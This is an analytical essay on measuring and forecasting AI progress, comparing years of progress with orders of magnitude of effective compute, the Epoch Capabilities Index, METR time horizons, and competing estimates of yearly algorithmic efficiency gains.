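The agreement between measures may be weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares ECI to IQ. Going from an IQ of 85 to 100 is not the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130, and the spacing of ECI scores likewise depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. The essay adds that benchmarks and models develop in response to each other. ECI and time horizons could therefore share a measurement error. If they do, the fact that both sped up in 2024 would not confirm that AI progress itself sped up.

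The point about spacing seems right, and Epoch AI concedes that it is hard to interpret what ECI measures. We therefore can't conclude that capability has grown 1.85 times as much in a year since 2024 as in a year before it. But we have no better grounds for treating all years as equal. Whichever scores we trust, a forecast given in "recent years" of progress is incomplete unless the forecaster specifies which years.

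### Two periods of three years

Davidson and Houlden illustrate what three years can bring with the progress from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and from GPT-3.5 to o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Epoch AI's tables make it possible to compare the two advances.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | no score | 119 | 147 |
| Time horizon | about 2 seconds | about 36 seconds | about 91 minutes |

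The time horizon grew about 15-fold in the first period and about 150-fold in the second. The first figure is very uncertain, because METR's interval for GPT-2 runs from practically zero to 8 seconds, and METR tested a version of GPT-3.5 from September 2023. Even so, the two periods are hard to describe as equal steps.

The periods also differ slightly in length. OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November 2019, ChatGPT in November 2022 and o3 in April 2025, so the first period lasted three years and the second about two and a half. If the second period instead starts with GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022, it lasts about three years and the first lasts less than two and a half.

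Progress after o3 was even faster, at least by these measures. METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months after o3, with an interval from under two hours to about twenty. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had an ECI score of 162.5 in Epoch AI's later dataset, compared with 147.1 for o3. That gain of 15 points in 14 months is more than half of the 28 points between GPT-3.5 and o3, and it took well under half the time. Three years at 14 points a year would add 42 points, one and a half times the gain from GPT-3.5 to o3.

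### Why forecasters use years anyway

Measuring AI progress in years includes gains that are hard to express in OOMs of effective compute, such as the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. Years are also easier to grasp than a factor of 1,000 in training efficiency, because many readers remember using the models of 2022 and 2025.

Because a year of progress includes so much, it is also hard to tell which parts of a past year would recur. Half or more of the progress may have come directly from new chips, and some of the software progress came from them indirectly. Davidson and Houlden note that each new scale of hardware gave researchers a chance to invent algorithms that nobody had looked for at that scale, and that these easy discoveries would run out if the hardware stopped growing. They allow for this when they estimate how fast software would improve, but a reader who pictures "three more years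 like the last three" will probably picture larger computers too.

Greenblatt calls years of progress a reasonable "qualitative intuition pump" but prefers OOMs, because several ways of estimating what effective compute buys have no equivalent for years. He also doubts that we can easily tell what five ordinary years would add to AI systems that can already automate AI research. The steps from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and to o3 both ended far below that level. He suggests finding a measure that rises smoothly through the human range, such as how much algorithmic progress a researcher gets out of a given amount of compute, and extrapolating its past growth over the forecast number of years.

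## How far do capability scores rise with effective compute?

Greenblatt asks for a score that rises smoothly as AI improves. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon both come close. If each OOM of effective compute adds about the same amount to one of these scores, we can convert a forecast in OOMs into a forecast of that score.

### How Epoch AI builds the index

A single benchmark can't track AI progress for long, because weak models all score near 0% on a hard benchmark and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The index links many benchmarks through the models tested on several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

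They give each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),  where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. In the paper, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has an ability of 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2, they would score 40% and 66% if the slope were 1, and 17% and 93% if it were 4. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predictions closest to the real scores.

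The scores don't determine a zero point or a unit. If we doubled every ability and difficulty and halved every slope, all the predictions would stay the same. Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the public index, so one unit on Ho and colleagues' scale is about 23 ECI points.

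In the statistical model behind the ECI, each extra point multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same factor, whatever the starting score. But an AI model with an ECI of 150 is not 20% more capable than one with 125, just as 25°C is not 25% hotter than 20°C.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. It still works fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Its errors follow a pattern in which Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite.

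### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. We can write the curve as

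P(success) = σ(b × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%.

This is the same S-curve as in ECI, with ln h as the model's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty. Epoch AI infers difficulty from how well AI models do, whereas METR gets it from how long people take. METR's scale therefore has a natural unit, time, but it depends on people being able to do the tasks.

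A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. According to a note on the measure's limitations from METR (2026), they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software.

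Ho and colleagues found a simple conversion between the two scales:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit relating ECI scores to METR's time horizons used about 60% of the models with published horizons. When tested on the other models, it explained 85% of the variation in their horizons. It implies that about four ECI points double the length of task a model can do. The estimated horizon is about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, a 48-fold increase.

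### One step, several exchange rates

GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a difference of about 24 points. To calculate points per OOM, we need to know how much effective compute grew between the two models, and forecasters disagree about that.

Eli Lifland counts the step between the two models as a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, or 4 OOMs, which gives 6 points per OOM. But OpenAI released the models 2.4 years apart, and at Davidson and Houlden's rate of 10 times a year, effective compute would have grown by only 2.4 OOMs, which gives 10 points per OOM. Greenblatt's rate of 15 times a year gives a figure between the two.

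| How we count GPT-4 to GPT-5 | OOMs | ECI points per OOM | Task length per OOM | Points in 6 OOMs | Task length in 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's count | 4.0 | 6 | 2.6× | 36 | 330× |
| 15× a year | 2.8 | 8.6 | 4.0× | 51 | 3,800× |
| 10× a year | 2.4 | 10 | 5.0× | 60 | 16,000× |

Six OOMs of effective compute come to between one and a half and two and a half more steps like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The gap between those two estimates looks far larger in task length, which is converted from ECI, than in ECI points. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, one and a half steps would lead to tasks of about two and a half working years, and two and a half steps to tasks of well over a century.

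The safest way to convert a forecast from OOMs to points is to use the growth rate behind that forecast. Greenblatt's median of 6 OOMs assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold in an ordinary year, so it corresponds to about 51 points. Applying Lifland's 6 points per OOM to Greenblatt's forecast would give a figure almost a third lower, because Lifland's count implies that effective compute grew about 46-fold a year.

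More scores alone won't show which count is right. We could test this directly by training a model with GPT-4's methods and 10,000 times its compute, then checking whether it matched GPT-5, but nobody can afford to. Each count therefore depends on how much compute the forecaster thinks the newer methods were worth.

Recent progress at Anthropic makes the problem worse. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a METR report of November 2026, which found that scores on Anthropic's own version of ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. If we still assume that effective compute grows tenfold a year, each OOM now adds almost twice as many points. If we instead keep the points per OOM constant, effective compute must be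 growing by almost twice as many OOMs a year. The scores fit both readings, but the second seems more natural because METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

### More compute with the same methods

The most quoted figure for task length comes from a LessWrong post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*. The post pairs METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and finds that models with 10 times the compute could do tasks about 5 times as long. The fit explains 73% of the variation. With only the four GPT models, the figure is 3.2 times.

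Models with more compute were mostly newer and had better software, so the fivefold increase reflects both compute and software. For example, Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. The author says the data can't separate the two effects. If each OOM of training compute came with another OOM from better software, the fivefold increase took 2 OOMs of effective compute, an increase of only about 2.2 times per OOM.

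Comparing models of different sizes that a company trained with the same methods avoids this problem. It also fits the definition of effective compute, which holds the methods fixed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, over about four OOMs of compute. They found that

horizon ∝ (effective compute)^0.454

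so each OOM multiplies task length by 10^0.454, or about 2.8. They inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. For the Llama models they used METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. The largest models also fell a little short of the trend, and a curve with diminishing returns fitted the data slightly better than a straight line.

Ho and colleagues made a similar estimate for ECI to measure algorithmic progress. Averaged over three generations of Llama, an OOM of compute added 0.39 units of ability, which is about 9 ECI points or, by their conversion, a fourfold increase in task length. But the generations differ a good deal:

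| Models | ECI points per OOM | Task length per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 9.5 | 4.6× |
| Llama 2 | 10.6 | 5.5× |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.4 | 2.8× |

The Llama 3.1 figure agrees with Whitfill and colleagues' estimate and is close to Lifland's accounting. The figures for the older Llama models are closer to 10 times a year. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result less than the others, although they found no strong reason to exclude it. Each generation had only four models, so the range of 6 to 11 points per OOM is probably a better guide than the average.

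None of these models is close to the level of the best human researchers. They also predate the heavy use of reasoning training, which accounts for part of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. One commenter on the LessWrong post expects the slopes to change as companies come to use as much compute for that training as for pretraining. All these studies varied physical compute, so they don't show whether an OOM of better software has the same effect as an OOM of physical compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

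### Is every tenfold increase in task length the same size?

The conversion also assumes that each tenfold increase in task length is an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a flexible curve between human time and difficulty for AI, using METR's results for 26 models and 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

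The increase from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 to about 3 hours with GPT-5 crossed most of that flat stretch. Some of this 48-fold increase was easy to get, and the next one should take more effective compute. So the estimates of 330 to 16,000 times for six OOMs are probably too high, unless something else speeds up the growth.

A simple model of mistakes suggests why horizons grow so quickly at all. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a task as n independent steps, each with a probability ε of failure. The chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to one half gives

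n ≈ 0.69 / ε

A model with a 1% error rate per step completes 69-step tasks half the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises that length to 693 steps. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, the length of task the model completes half the time grows as a power of compute.

On this account, a model can extend its horizon tenfold by making a tenth as many mistakes, without learning to do any step that a professional would find difficult. Real work isn't a series of independent steps, because people and AI agents can notice and correct errors. But if the account is even roughly right, a thousandfold increase in horizon could mostly reflect greater reliability. Such reliability would be very valuable, but it is different from having ideas that the best researchers could not have had.

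### Why the scales stop near expert level

A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all get nearly everything right. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model 4 units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 98%, and one 5 units above scores 99%. Mistakes in the questions can easily hide that difference. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks, but their difficulty is uncertain until some models do well on them. ECI also has no fixed point for human ability, so we can't tell from the index alone how far a given score is above the best researcher.

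Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, but METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, it needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But on 8 May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

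The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had to estimate many of them. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting for noise in these estimates might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out reductions from 0% to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that such errors affect levels much more than trends. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

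Longer tasks would raise the ceiling for a while but can't remove it. If an AI did better than people at tasks of every length, its success rate might never fall to 50%, in which case its horizon would be infinite. A main contributor to METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), finds this a good argument for expecting horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point. In the AI Futures timelines model, changing the assumed strength of this effect can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

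An infinite horizon would also hide further progress, because an AI slightly better than the best researchers and an AI far beyond them could both have infinite horizons. The scale can't include problems that no person can solve, because they have no human completion time. Even very long finite horizons are hard to interpret, since someone working on a three-year project talks to colleagues and gets feedback from a manager, and METR had no tasks of that kind as of January 2026.

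*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses task horizons to model the automation of AI research. Tadepalli estimates from METR's task lengths that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. If each OOM of effective compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, one OOM would automate about three quarters of that work, and six would leave about one part in 3,700. The model defines capability as the share of tasks AI can do, and it counts doing a task better as equivalent to doing it more cheaply. Capability therefore can't exceed 100%, so this measure can't show any further gains in a forecast that starts from full automation.

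In November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's newest tests include far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check, but did worse where success depends on judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

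In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a similar gap in data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend would suggest, and at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend. A gap is plausible because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and companies can train models on that kind of work. An OOM of effective compute may therefore improve a model's ability to choose a research direction much less than its ability to finish a well-defined program. METR's test of AI-designed evaluations can't yet be used to measure the difference, because every model fails it and the scores therefore don't show how performance changes with compute.

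## How are efficiency gains measured?

Most of the conversions so far depend on how fast effective compute grows, and about half of that growth comes from better software. Better software can't be counted the way chips can, so researchers measure how much compute it saves. Their estimates of the gain range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60 per year.

### From two training runs to a yearly rate

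To calculate an efficiency multiplier, we choose a level of performance and divide the compute that older methods need to reach it by the compute that newer methods need.

Here is an example with invented numbers. In January 2023 a company uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model that scores 70% on some test. In July 2024 another company reaches 70% with 10²³ FLOP. The efficiency multiplier is 8. A multiplier M over t years becomes a yearly rate like this:

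yearly rate = M^(1/t)

An 8-fold efficiency gain over a year and a half is 8^(1/1.5), or a factor of 4 per year. That is 0.6 OOMs a year, which means the compute needed halves every six months.

Short gaps between releases can produce absurd rates. If the second model had come out after only six months, the same multiplier would have given 64 times a year. In a real case from Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute, and came out about a month later. A fivefold saving in one month compounds to 5¹², or about 240 million times, a year. Ho doubts that this reflects real software progress.

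Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the procedure almost literally. Their target was the score of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that named the object in a photograph within five guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained newer networks on the same photographs and recorded how much compute each had used when it matched AlexNet. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass took half the arithmetic. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year over the seven years.

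Small choices, such as when to stop training, affected the measured gain. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the remaining passes added 0.3 points. If training had stopped after 62 passes, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of task mattered even more. In machine translation, the compute needed for a fixed score fell 61-fold in three years, or about 4-fold a year.

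Hernandez and Brown counted arithmetic operations instead of money because prices also reflect other kinds of progress. For a higher accuracy target on the same photographs, newer networks cut the number of operations tenfold, while entrants in a public contest cut the cost 184-fold, partly because cloud computing became cheaper and the chips were used more efficiently.

### Estimates from models that already exist

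Retraining large language models at many sizes would cost too much, so most researchers work with models that others have already trained. For its 2024 study, Epoch AI collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with their parameters, training tokens, publication dates and losses on standard texts. It fitted a scaling law with two sources of error, too few parameters and too few tokens:

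L = A / (effective N)^α + B / (effective D)^β

A computer fits the constants and the yearly growth of effective N and D to the losses. The two growth rates combine into one for compute. In another invented example, if better software halved the parameters needed every 24 months and the tokens needed every 12 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of a little under 3 times a year. Epoch AI compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well they predicted the performance of models left out of the fit, and the ten best gave a similar median. In a later essay, Ho gave a wider interval for the result, from 1.5 to 64 times a year, calculated with updated data.

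Compute and software improved together, as in the data on task length, and the formula has to divide the improvement between them. It also assumes that all developers had equally good software at any given date, which Ho concedes is false. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

Ho and colleagues try to separate the two influences in their *Rosetta Stone* paper. They write a model's capability as

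C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k says how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the software. For k they use the average slope of the three Llama generations, 0.39 units of capability per OOM. They then subtract the contribution of compute from each leading model's score, and treat the remainder as software.

On this account, software added 0.30 units a year. That was worth 0.30/0.39, or 0.77 OOMs, which is about 6 times.

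The estimated efficiency gain is 4 times a year using the slope of Llama 2 and 20 times a year using that of Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1's slope is flatter, so compute accounts for less of each year's improvement and software's share rises from 0.26 units a year to 0.40. Each unit is also equivalent to more compute when the slope is flatter. Across the three Llama generations, the intervals run from 1 to 50 times a year.

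The calculation also assumes that better software saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, but experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that this fraction grows with scale.

### Catch-up progress

The highest of these estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress, a rise in the best capability of any model, is harder to measure because that requires knowing how well old methods would have done with far more compute than anyone gave them.

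Scher expects catch-up to be faster in some respects. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, and they know the goal is achievable because someone has already reached it.

His method is statistically simple. He combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, he finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He fits a straight line to the logarithm of these models' training compute over time, and its slope is the rate of catch-up.

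| Score reached | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in compute | 16× | 70× | 11× | 9× | 210× | 17× | 26× | 17× | 30,000× | 2× | 11× | 6× |
| Models on the line | 7 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The median slope is a 16-fold efficiency gain per year. Scher also averages the slopes using weights he chose himself, with zero weight for scores of 50 and above, where each trend line is based on only two models. This weighted average is 1.76 orders of magnitude per year, or a 57-fold gain, which he rounds to 60.

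As a check, he compares two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of roughly 40 times a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and costs more to run despite being smaller, so using it offsets some of the saving in training.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected on LessWrong that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. He argued that both had used so much compute that almost any later model would look like a breakthrough by comparison.

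In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher replied that he had already tested for this by removing one model at a time and redrawing the lines. Llama 3.1-405B affects only the line at 25 points, and it isn't the most influential model there. Without Grok 3, the line at 45 points still falls by 3.5 orders of magnitude a year. The lines at 30, 35 and 40 points include neither model and fall by a factor of 17 to 26 a year. He then removed both models and reran the whole analysis. The weighted average dropped from 57× to 44× a year, and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, but he thought the drop was large given that effectively only one model had been removed, and he preferred the median.

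Scher's reply deals with those two models, but the 60-fold figure still depends heavily on the line at 45 points. Without it, and with his other weights unchanged, the average falls to about 25 times a year. That line is hard to trust because Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher himself says nobody discovered a tenfold software improvement in that week. The median of 16 is the better summary of his data.

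Scher's own overall estimate is a 20-fold gain per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. He and Shah also made different predictions about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model that took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher expected another model to match its score within a year using a twentieth of the compute, and Shah expected about a thirteenth. Shah thought such a test would overstate catch-up progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, but he agreed that 3-fold per year was too low.

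### Post-training gains as extra compute

Most of these estimates capture pretraining better than post-training, because companies publish little about the compute they use for post-training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measured the value of individual post-training methods. Aschenbrenner's figure of 5 to 30 times for scaffolding and tools comes from this survey.

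Researchers can measure a method's efficiency gain by taking a model trained with compute C and recording its score with and without the method. They then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the method would need to reach the higher score. The ratio C′/C is the method's *compute-equivalent gain*.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could often estimate only a minimum gain. In one study, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model trained to recognise correct solutions picked one. Together they beat a version with 175 billion parameters without this help. The larger version had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26 times. But answering each question took about 200 times as much computation.

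| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | unchanged |
| Chain of thought | over 9× on many benchmarks | 10× |
| Choosing among 100 solutions | over 26× on mathematics | 200× |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10× on a range of benchmarks | unchanged |
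| Training on human instructions and preferences | over 3,900× at following instructions, nothing on many other language tasks | unchanged |

Training a model to use these methods usually took less than 1% of its original training compute. But the gain on one benchmark is a poor guide to the gain on another. When Google researchers trained a model further on carefully cleaned scientific text, the estimated gain was 5 times on school mathematics problems and 1,700 times on the harder MATH benchmark. Adding a majority vote among many of the model's answers raised the MATH figure to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high. They assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so when compute barely improves a score, a modest gain in points becomes an enormous estimated gain in compute.

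These gains are also not yearly rates. To convert them, we would need to know how many such methods researchers find in a year and how far their benefits add up, and Davidson and colleagues could not determine either. The main yearly figure Ho found for post-training is Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold gain, published without supporting reasoning.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

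The studies cover different periods and different kinds of progress. Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold gain per year covers pretraining up to 2023. Scher's data run from 2023 to 2025 and include reasoning models, so his estimate of software progress includes gains that the earlier study deliberately left out. Ho thinks progress may also have sped up in recent years, as post-training became more important.

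But the choice of method matters even with the same data. Ho and colleagues' main estimate is 6 times a year. A standard regression gave them 20, and lines like Scher's gave a median of 10, with a range from 2 to 400. That median is not far from Scher's own, which is 16. Much of the gap between 6 and 16 could therefore come from how the researchers drew their lines. Most of the gap between 16 and 57 comes from how Scher averaged his lines.

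The level of capability matters too, as the twelve lines in his table show. Hernandez and Brown found almost the same rate at two levels of image recognition, with the compute needed halving every 16 months at one and every 17 at the other. Nobody has shown such agreement for language models. The lines that fall fastest or slowest are often based on a few models, so it's hard to know whether progress differed between levels or the compute estimates were wrong.

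Researchers also disagree about whether to count gains from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an older language model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. This is a more than 30-fold reduction, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their main estimate. Scher includes them because developers will keep using existing models to train new ones.

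Scher's choice to include distilled models makes sense for predicting how soon smaller companies can copy a capability. It makes less sense for a company that already has the best model, because there is no better model to learn from. The choice may not explain much of the spread in estimates. Developers often don't disclose distillation, so nobody can exclude every distilled model, and Ho and colleagues got similar results when they left the distilled models in.

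All these estimates also count gains from better training data as software progress. Epoch AI's 2024 study could not distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Ho now suspects that data accounts for most of the gain, because models now learn mainly from filtered text and examples generated by other models instead of raw web pages. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a company in late 2024 could have trained a model like GPT-2 with a millionth of the compute OpenAI used, and he doubts that changes in network design could explain a saving that large.

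Ho's best guess in 2026 was that training efficiency, including post-training, grows 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He also describes a simpler comparison between two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Judging by how MMLU scores rose with compute in OpenAI's other models, that improvement corresponds to efficiency growing 2- to 5-fold a year.

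### Half an OOM a year or nearly two

Davidson and Houlden's main forecast concerns six years of software progress, and they count each year as a fourfold gain in efficiency. Other annual rates give very different numbers of orders of magnitude for the same six years.

| Yearly gain from software | OOMs per year | OOMs in six years | Years needed for 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (Epoch AI, pretraining) | 0.5 | 2.9 | 12.6 |
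| 4× (Davidson and Houlden) | 0.6 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 0.8 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 16× (MIRI, median) | 1.2 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| 57× (MIRI, weighted average) | 1.8 | 10.5 | 3.4 |

AI improved by the same amount over a given past year whichever row is correct. If software progress that year was nearly two OOMs rather than half an OOM, each OOM must have produced less improvement. A forecast of 6 OOMs therefore implies much more capability if the forecaster accepts the first row than if they accept the last.

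Combining the rows with other measurements can give impossible results. The Llama models gained about 9 ECI points per OOM on average. At that average, a 57-fold software gain per year would add 16 points a year by itself. But the best ECI score has risen by only about 14 points a year since September 2024, and that includes the growth in compute. A 10-fold gain per year would add 9 points and leave 5 for compute. The 57-fold rate fits only if an OOM adds much less than the Llama average. At Llama 3.1's 6.4 points per OOM, it would add 11 points a year, leaving about 3 for compute.

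## Do efficiency gains extend the frontier?

Suppose researchers find software that reaches GPT-4's level with a hundredth of the compute. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, so the new method needs about 2 × 10²³. This saving is catch-up progress, and researchers can observe it. They would naturally infer from it that the new method, given the full 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would do as well as GPT-4's methods would with 2 × 10²⁷. That improvement would be frontier progress, the kind of progress a software intelligence explosion would have to consist of.

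Let f(C) be the efficiency multiplier at compute C, so that the new method needs only C / f(C) to match the old method at C. The measurement gives f(C) = 100 when C is GPT-4's compute. The inference holds only if f(100C) = 100, the same multiplier at a level of performance the old method has never reached.

### Two lines with different slopes

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tested whether the multiplier stays the same as compute grows. They trained small language models of two designs on the same web text. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual design before 2017, processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer, the design behind almost every large language model since, can access all the earlier tokens directly. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters, and the Transformers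 had 1.6 to 29 million.

The researchers took 1.9 as the loss that no model could avoid on this text, and fitted a power law to the rest:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Each additional OOM of compute removes about 19% of the avoidable loss for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM. Plotting avoidable loss against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line for each design, and the horizontal distance between the lines is the compute that the Transformer saves, in OOMs. The Transformer's line is steeper, so the gap widens as the models improve. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. If we extend the lines to the amounts of compute typical in 2017, the LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much. A single multiplier for the Transformer is therefore accurate only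 at the scale where someone measured it.

Most other inventions behaved differently. The researchers undid four improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 and found that together they had reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33, although multiplying their separate effects predicts a factor of 3.55. The reduction was about the same at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues found one more gain that depends on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and training text should grow equally. The two recipes work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, and the newer one pulls ahead at larger sizes. Putting everything together at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for 2023, gives this estimate:

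| Change | Multiplier at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7× |
| Gains that do not depend on scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total, counted in OOMs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only about 20-fold.

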